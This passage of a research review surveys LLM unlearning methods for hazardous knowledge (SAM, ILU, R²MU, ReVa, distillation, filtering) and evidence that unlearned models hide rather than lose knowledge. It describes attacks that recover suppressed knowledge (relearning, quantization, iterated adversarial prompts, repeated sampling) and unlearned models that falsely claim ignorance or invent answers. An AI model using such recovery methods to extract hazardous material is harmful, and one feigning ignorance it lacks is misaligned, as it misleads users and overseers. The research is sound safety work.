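| RMU | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

SAM slows relearning considerably but does not stop it. Without SAM, relearning from 60 samples brings NPO's unlearning effectiveness back to 0.37, almost exactly where the model began. With SAM, the same attack lowers effectiveness from 0.74 to 0.45, undoing about three quarters of the forgetting. SAM does much better against 20 samples, which lower effectiveness only to 0.70. Three passes over the same 20 samples lower it to 0.59, compared with 0.37 for plain NPO.

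The samples contain biology, so some of the recovery could be new learning. But 60 samples seem very unlikely to teach a model nearly everything it used to know about the subject. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a cleaner test, in which the facts used for retraining give no information about the facts in the exam.

The defence lowers general accuracy by only two points, from 0.44 to 0.42. NPO causes most of the drop from the original model's 0.58. RMU keeps nearly all of that accuracy but falls to 0.39 after only 20 samples, and SAM barely helps it. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU edits just three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Consistent with this, RMU became more robust when they applied the imagined attack to the first seven layers instead of just those three.

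SAM also helped against adversarial prompts, which made plain NPO less effective but did not weaken NPO with SAM. SAM gave less protection against relearning copyrighted news. NPO had reduced verbatim recall of BBC articles from 58.29 to zero on the MUSE scale, and relearning raised it to 56.57. With SAM, recall after relearning was still 51.47.

### Invariance

Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), from Wang and colleagues, is meant to protect against ordinary further training instead of a deliberate attack.

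It comes from invariant risk minimization, the subject of Zhang's 2023 paper. Finding a representation that suits a single predictor $w$ in every environment is hard to do directly, so the practical version replaces $w$ with a dummy multiplier set to 1 and penalizes the model if changing the multiplier would reduce its error in any environment. ILU adds the same penalty to unlearning:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;\mathcal{D})\big\|^2,$$

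where $\ell_u$ is the whole unlearning objective, including its retain loss, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset for some other task. The idea is that if the model is already settled on that task, later training has less reason to disturb it. This is only a partial safeguard. A model may gain nothing from a different multiplier and still gain a great deal from changes to its billions of weights, so the case for ILU has to rest on experiments.

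Wang and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then trained the model on six ordinary tasks, one at a time, including school mathematics, news classification and spotting paraphrases. They measured unlearning effectiveness at three points in each training run and averaged the results. Across the six tasks, RMU scored an average of 0.42 alone and 0.65 with ILU. Both versions learned the new tasks about equally well, with average accuracies of 82.43% and 82.32%. ILU improved NPO's score less, from 0.47 to 0.56.

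ILU had used only one of the six datasets, the mathematics problems, but the protection extended to the other five. Using three datasets did not improve the result. Using the forget set as $\mathcal{D}$ was worse, probably because the penalty then encourages the model to do well on the material it is supposed to forget.

One possible explanation is the direction in which the weights move. After NPO, further training partly reversed the change that unlearning had made, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two directions. After NPO with ILU, the cosine was 0.09, so further training moved the weights almost at right angles to that change.

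ILU is weaker than SAM against someone who trains on the forget set itself. After a 60-sample attack, RMU scored 0.36, RMU with ILU 0.54 and RMU with SAM 0.60. But in Fan and colleagues' experiments, RMU with SAM scored just 0.40 after an attack of the same size on the same model. The papers evidently used different settings, since plain NPO starts at 0.52 in one and 0.74 in the other. SAM's benefit seems to depend heavily on these settings, so a single figure from either paper deserves some caution.

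ILU is much faster than simulating further training during unlearning. On a Llama model with eight billion weights, ILU took about two hours and scored 0.70 after further training. Tamper-resistant safeguards, a method that does this simulation, also scored 0.70 but took about 124 hours. Plain NPO scored 0.61 and took 15 minutes, so ILU's improvement on this model was modest.

### Why a better optimizer can forget less durably

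SAM and ILU change what the developer minimizes. The group also studied the optimizer, the procedure that does the minimizing, in papers from 2024 and 2025 whose findings at first seem to conflict.

A first-order optimizer such as Adam, the usual choice, follows the slope of the loss. A second-order optimizer also uses its curvature. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, were drawn to curvature by an older technique that estimates how the weights would differ if certain examples had never been in the training data, and then makes that correction in one step:

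$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+H^{-1}g.$$

$H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and $g$ is the gradient from the forget set. One large correction is inaccurate, and calculating $H^{-1}$ for a language model is impractical. SOUL therefore takes many smaller steps with Sophia, an optimizer that estimates only the diagonal of $H$ and limits the size of each update.

They tested SOUL on TOFU, a set of invented author biographies. With gradient difference, Adam-style first-order unlearning left the model 72.75% accurate on the authors it should have forgotten, and SOUL reduced this to 10.25%. Accuracy on the authors it should have remembered fell from 76.50% to 72.25%. With NPO, accuracy on the forgotten authors was 16% with or without SOUL. Some of this forgetting was rather crude. When asked about a forgotten author's book, the model unlearned with SOUL and gradient difference replied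 with a row of brackets.

In October 2025, Lang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Downgrade to Upgrade* that simpler optimizers produced more durable forgetting. Some of these keep only the sign of each number in the gradient. Zeroth-order optimizers don't calculate a gradient at all. They nudge the weights in random directions $u_i$ and compare the losses on either side:

$$\widehat{\nabla}f(\theta)=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

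On average, the zeroth-order method follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over nearby weights. Like SAM, it therefore tends towards weights where small changes do little harm, but SAM guards against the worst nearby change rather than a typical one.

The team then tested the unlearned models with relearning and 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. NPO with Adam had completely stopped a model from reciting Harry Potter, but quantization raised verbatim recall to 48.5, about half the original model's 99.8. With a sign-based optimizer, recall rose to only 15.6. The zeroth-order optimizer removed less at first, leaving recall at 20.7, but quantization lowered it to 16.2. Sophia, the optimizer used in SOUL, was the least robust to quantization of those compared.

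These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jia and colleagues mainly measured how much a model had forgotten immediately after unlearning, and said they had not tested robustness comprehensively. Lang and colleagues measured how much forgetting remained after someone changed the weights. A precise optimizer can find a narrow spot where the forget loss is very low, while a noisy one tends to miss such spots and settle somewhere broader, where the loss may be higher but changes less when the weights move. This explanation is plausible, though the authors say they don't yet know whether simpler optimizers improve robustness in general.

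Their hybrid method alternates between Adam, for precision, and a zeroth-order optimizer, for stability. In tests on the Harry Potter books, recall stayed at zero after quantization, and knowledge stayed at zero after relearning. The method took 21.9 minutes, compared with 35.9 for SAM.

Some of this durability may come from damage and not from cleaner forgetting, since a damaged model is likely to be harder to retrain on anything. In the same table, the original model scored 37.3% on ARC-Challenge, a science exam that is mostly four-way multiple choice. NPO with Adam had already lowered the score to 27.3%, and the hybrid NPO model scored 23.5%, no better than guessing. The news results were also less dramatic. After relearning, the hybrid model scored 32.0 for knowledge of the forgotten articles, against 50.0 with Adam and 54.4 for the original model after the same training.

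### When the reasoning gives the answer away

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed that unlearning methods based only on the answer can miss what appears in those steps.

They applied RMU to a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.82% to 30.71%, which looks like successful unlearning. They then had another model, o3-mini, sort the written reasoning into four categories:

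- irrelevant to the question
- adding relevant knowledge
- correctly ruling out a wrong option
- pointing to the right answer

Only the first counted as a success, and 19.71% of the reasoning fell into the other three. For a model with 14 billion weights, the figure was 31.18%.

Telling the smaller model to skip its reasoning reduced the leaks only to 18.85%. Penalizing words such as "wait", which often mark a new step of thought, left them at 19.56%. The team's own method, R²MU, applies RMU to the reasoning itself. It cuts each forget text into segments, prompts the model to reason about each one, and pushes the representations of that reasoning towards a random vector. The full objective is

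$$\ell_{\text{RMU}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}.$$

The middle term produces the push, and the last term keeps the model's representations of worked mathematics solutions close to the original ones. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these two terms.

Leaks fell to 1.02% in the smaller model and to zero in the larger one. With the mathematics term, the smaller model averaged 52.63% on the three reasoning tests, almost the same as the original 52.74%, but it scored zero on all three without the term.

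However, unreadable reasoning also counts as irrelevant, so a model could pass this test by producing gibberish whenever the subject came up. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested R²MU on a different benchmark, about invented authors, and found that the reasoning became incoherent on 95% to 100% of questions about the forgotten authors. It often repeated itself without reaching an answer. They were testing a rival method and applied R²MU to a task it was not designed for, so the rate on hazardous knowledge may be lower. Even so, a model that produces gibberish about a subject may still retain knowledge of it. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test whether adversarial prompts or further training would bring that knowledge back.

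## 2024 to 2026: do unlearned models lose the knowledge or hide it?

While Liu's group was making erasure harder to reverse, other researchers were testing whether unlearning erases anything. Most concluded that current methods mainly hide knowledge. Zhang doesn't seem to have answered them publicly, so readers usually have to infer a reply from experiments the group ran for other reasons.

### Retraining on independent facts

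Fan and colleagues' relearning tests don't show how much of the recovery is new learning, and nobody knows how many examples a model with no trace of the subject would have needed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided both problems by choosing facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events.

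Their definition of removal is stricter than the usual one. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Had the correct year been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

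Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. The retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the facts in the test. If the model gets those right, the facts must still have been in the weights. Keeping the test facts out of the retraining also lets the attacker train for much longer without invalidating the test. They used 628 questions and up to six training passes.

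They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. They scored each method by its recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method that kept most of the model's other abilities. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, accuracy on the historical dates was still high after retraining.

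The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. That is still far too much recovery for a method meant to remove knowledge.

The result was different for facts that the researchers had added in a later round of training. They taught the model the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. TOFU also tests unlearning on invented people that researchers have taught the model about, so SOUL's good results there may not carry over to hazardous knowledge that a model picked up in its original training.

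Deeb and Roger's main experiments came before SAM and ILU, the group's defences against further training. SAM would probably have slowed the recovery without preventing it, since 60 samples were enough to undo most of its forgetting and Deeb and Roger trained on ten times as many. They also recovered the knowledge from a model protected by RepNoise, another method meant to resist further training.

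Passing Deeb and Roger's test would not prove that the knowledge was removed either, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not expose the others. They also concede that safety may not require removal, as long as the information is hard enough to reach. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, caution that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. This is a serious problem for tests that retrain the model on hazardous texts, but much less of one for tests that use independent facts.

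### Dangerous combinations of harmless knowledge

In January 2025, Barez, Fu and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can combine pieces of harmless information for a harmful purpose. This problem would remain even if unlearning worked perfectly on every fact. Someone who understands how programs handle memory, for instance, can use that knowledge to attack software or to repair it. Removing this knowledge from a model would deprive the people who repair software of a useful assistant, but if developers keep it, a capable model may work out the dangerous part by itself.

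This makes the usual definition of removal less reassuring, because that definition compares recovering the knowledge with teaching it from scratch. If a model can derive the knowledge in a few steps from what it still knows, teaching it from scratch takes little effort. The knowledge could then count as removed while the model remained dangerous. Deeb and Roger's test can't check for this, because it needs facts that can't be derived from one another.

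The closest evidence in Zhang's work comes from images, and applying it to this question is an inference. None of the nine methods in *UnlearnCanvas* could reliably erase a combination such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh without damaging related pictures, which supports Barez and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues later did much better, but they knew in advance which combinations to forbid, and nobody can write such a list for biology or computer security.

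R²MU, which disrupts a model's reasoning about hazardous texts, might help a little, since a model has to reason to combine the pieces. But the forget set determines which reasoning it learns to disrupt, and a dangerous chain of reasoning might contain only steps that look like ordinary science.

The two camps hold fairly similar views and disagree mostly about how much of AI safety can rely on unlearning. Stephen Casper, one of Barez's co-authors, also wrote a paper with Liu on rethinking unlearning for language models.

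### Starting again with a fresh network

Other critics accept that current methods suppress knowledge but think an extra step can fix this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an idealized experiment. They took a model that had learned the unwanted material and trained it to imitate a second model that had never seen it. The first model came to behave almost the same as the second, but a little further training brought the unwanted ability back.

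They then trained a fresh network, with random weights, on the same outputs. It learned the behaviour that developers want but had none of the old knowledge, and it was much slower to relearn. So two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in what an attacker could recover from them, which is a problem for judging unlearning by behaviour alone.

Distillation means training one network on another's outputs. Distilling into a new network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise. They mix random noise into a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then train that copy to match the unlearned model. More noise makes the forgetting more durable but requires more training. In small models trained on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to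 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

Even 60% of a full training run takes an enormous amount of compute for a large model. ILU took only about two hours, which suggests that methods like Zhang's would still be useful where distillation takes too much compute. This advantage shrinks if a company already distils its large models into smaller ones, because it could unlearn first with little extra compute. But on whether unlearned models lose knowledge or hide it, Lee and colleagues' results support the strict standard of Zhang's group and count against its usual practice of editing the trained weights.

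Some researchers still pursue editing. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)*, Sondej and Yang (2025) attribute the failures to methods that disrupt representations the model uses for many other things. Their method finds these common representations and excludes them before calculating the weight update. They report that it robustly unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts while preserving general performance.

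The other alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for this partly on the grounds that unlearning fails after just a few steps of adversarial training. It attributes the failure to the way models are organized, which it says does not suit such precise changes.

Filtering does nothing for a model that already exists, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and retrain the model. Filtering also requires someone to recognize the dangerous passages, the same difficulty that Triantafillou and colleagues found with listing every instance of a concept. Barez and colleagues' objection still applies, because a model trained on filtered data can combine the harmless facts that remain.

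Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including the virologists to whom Li and colleagues wanted to give the original model. Anthropic, working with AE Studio, has tested a way around this called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). It adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge. When the model trains on text from a category, only that category's module changes, so developers can later remove that module. GRAM is meant to give the benefits of many separately filtered models while training only one. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

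### Does "I don't know" mean that the model has forgotten?

Zhang and Liu also co-wrote *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper about how unlearned models answer their users. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. Neither told the user that it didn't know.

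Their definition of honest unlearning requires a model to preserve both its abilities and its honesty on material it should keep. On material it should forget, the model has to forget effectively, admit that it doesn't know, and keep to that answer when the user rephrases or repeats the question. Inventing a plausible substitute counts as dishonest.

None of the nine methods they tested met this standard. Those based on gradient ascent did the most damage. The original Zephyr-7B answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly and scored 99% for following instructions. After NPO it answered 53 correctly and scored zero, and adding SAM made no difference to either figure. This result counts against SAM, which had seemed to do almost no damage when Fan and colleagues tested it with a multiple-choice exam. NPO with SAM may be durable partly because the model can hardly answer anything.

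Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option in the exam. After NPO, one model with eight billion weights chose it on 71.01% of the questions, an apparent admission of ignorance. When they replaced the option with a remark about liking the weather in California, the model chose that remark 71.12% of the time.

Training the model directly to say "I don't know" had a different fault. In the same eight-billion-parameter model, it raised the refusal rate from 5.92% to 15.01%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only slightly, from 71.09% to 70.70%. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge.

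Their own method, ReVa (Refusal-Vector Alignment), adds a second step after RMU. They give the unlearned model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has, and average its internal representations just before it replies. This gives a vector $r$ that stands for the model's state when it is about to admit ignorance. ReVa then uses RMU's forget loss with $r$ in place of the random vector:

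$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\|M_\theta(x)-c\,r\|^2.$$

The table shows how often Zephyr-7B refused to answer biology questions from the forget set when asked once, and how often it still refused after a follow-up. BLUR is a version of RMU that uses bi-level optimization.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
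| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

ReVa clearly makes refusals more stable, and it took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for a standard method of training refusals. However, the follow-up was a fairly easy test. The model had to say whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and "yes" counted as keeping to the refusal, so a model that tends to agree would do well. In a longer test with rephrased questions, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth. It also did poorly on the multiple-choice version, where it chose "I don't know" less than 10% of the time.

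A model that says it doesn't know an answer may still have the knowledge. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa without RMU, accuracy on the hazardous questions was 64.73%, almost the same as the original 64.70%. When they applied RMU first, accuracy was about 31%. The forgetting therefore depends on RMU, and Fan and colleagues had largely undone RMU's effect with 20 samples. Gu and colleagues did not test ReVa against relearning.

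If an unlearned model still has the knowledge, its answer "I don't know" is false. By the paper's own reasoning about masked knowledge, a model must have forgotten something before it can honestly say so, so honesty can't serve as the evidence of forgetting. In response to a related concern, the paper says its measure covers what typical users see when they repeat a question, not what a determined attacker could extract, and that ReVa does not eliminate weaknesses in longer conversations. This goal is sensible, but more modest than removing the knowledge.

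### High forgetting scores and high leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested adversarial prompts on a small Llama model that had unlearned two of TOFU's invented authors. A second model wrote the prompts and revised them when they failed, and a third judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* presented the study to a wider audience in November 2026.

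The results below include SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO from Liu's group that Zhang did not co-write, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour on ordinary questions resembles that of a model that never saw the two authors, and the best score is 1. Leakage is the share of replies to adversarial prompts that revealed the answer, according to the judge.

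| Method | Forget quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO has an almost perfect forgetting score but reduced leakage by less than 13 percentage points. Evidently, a method can score well on ordinary questions and still give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

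The leakage figures are less exact than they look. The judge rated each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. A model never trained on data about the authors would also produce plausible wrong answers, so its leakage would probably not be zero. That model would be a better comparison than the one with no unlearning. The test also covered only 40 questions.

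None of these methods used SAM or ILU. NPO with SAM might have leaked less here, since Fan and colleagues had found that adversarial prompts did not weaken it. But Gu and colleagues' results suggest that it resisted those prompts because it could no longer follow instructions well, including an attacker's.

Knowledge can leak without any adversarial prompt. Many evaluations have the model pick the likeliest next word every time, while real chatbots usually choose with some randomness. *Leak@k*, a 2026 conference paper, measures the chance that forgotten information appears at least once in $k$ answers, and finds that almost all existing methods fail under this more realistic condition. If a single answer leaks with probability $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance is

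$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a leak in only 2% of answers, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing one.

### Answers that still rank first

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for hidden knowledge inside publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

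The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual exam, where a model picks a letter from A to D. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

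This is strong evidence that a score near 25% can be misleading. The method requires no retraining, so the experimenters can't have taught the models the answers. But some correct answers may stand out because of their wording, and a model never trained on cybersecurity material could rank those first too. The result also doesn't show that the other nine models lost the knowledge, since knowledge can be in the weights without showing up in these probabilities.

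The study also suggests how the hiding works. In one group of models, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption in the later calculations, much as RMU's random vector is meant to do. In another, which includes models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO, the right answer seems to form partway through the network and then disappears near the end. Both patterns fit the methods' shared objective, which rewards any kind of failure on the forget set.

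凤凰网 names gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR (the tamper-resistant method that Wang and colleagues compared with ILU), K-FADE and CUT. None of these uses sharpness-aware or invariance training, so the reported results are stronger evidence against the older methods that Zhang's co-authors set out to improve than against SAM or ILU. Whether SAM and ILU would do better on the same test is an open question. They might not, because both were designed to keep answers from coming back after the weights change, and neither specifically targets the probabilities that Shone and Dunlap measured.

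*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, includes ILU combined with RMU and, separately, with NPO. Of the six biology models, only the one with RMU and ILU had refusals that the author could trace to a single clear direction in its internal activity. Removing that direction cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to zero. Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more correct answers, but refusals that depend on one removable direction look more like suppression of knowledge than removal of it.
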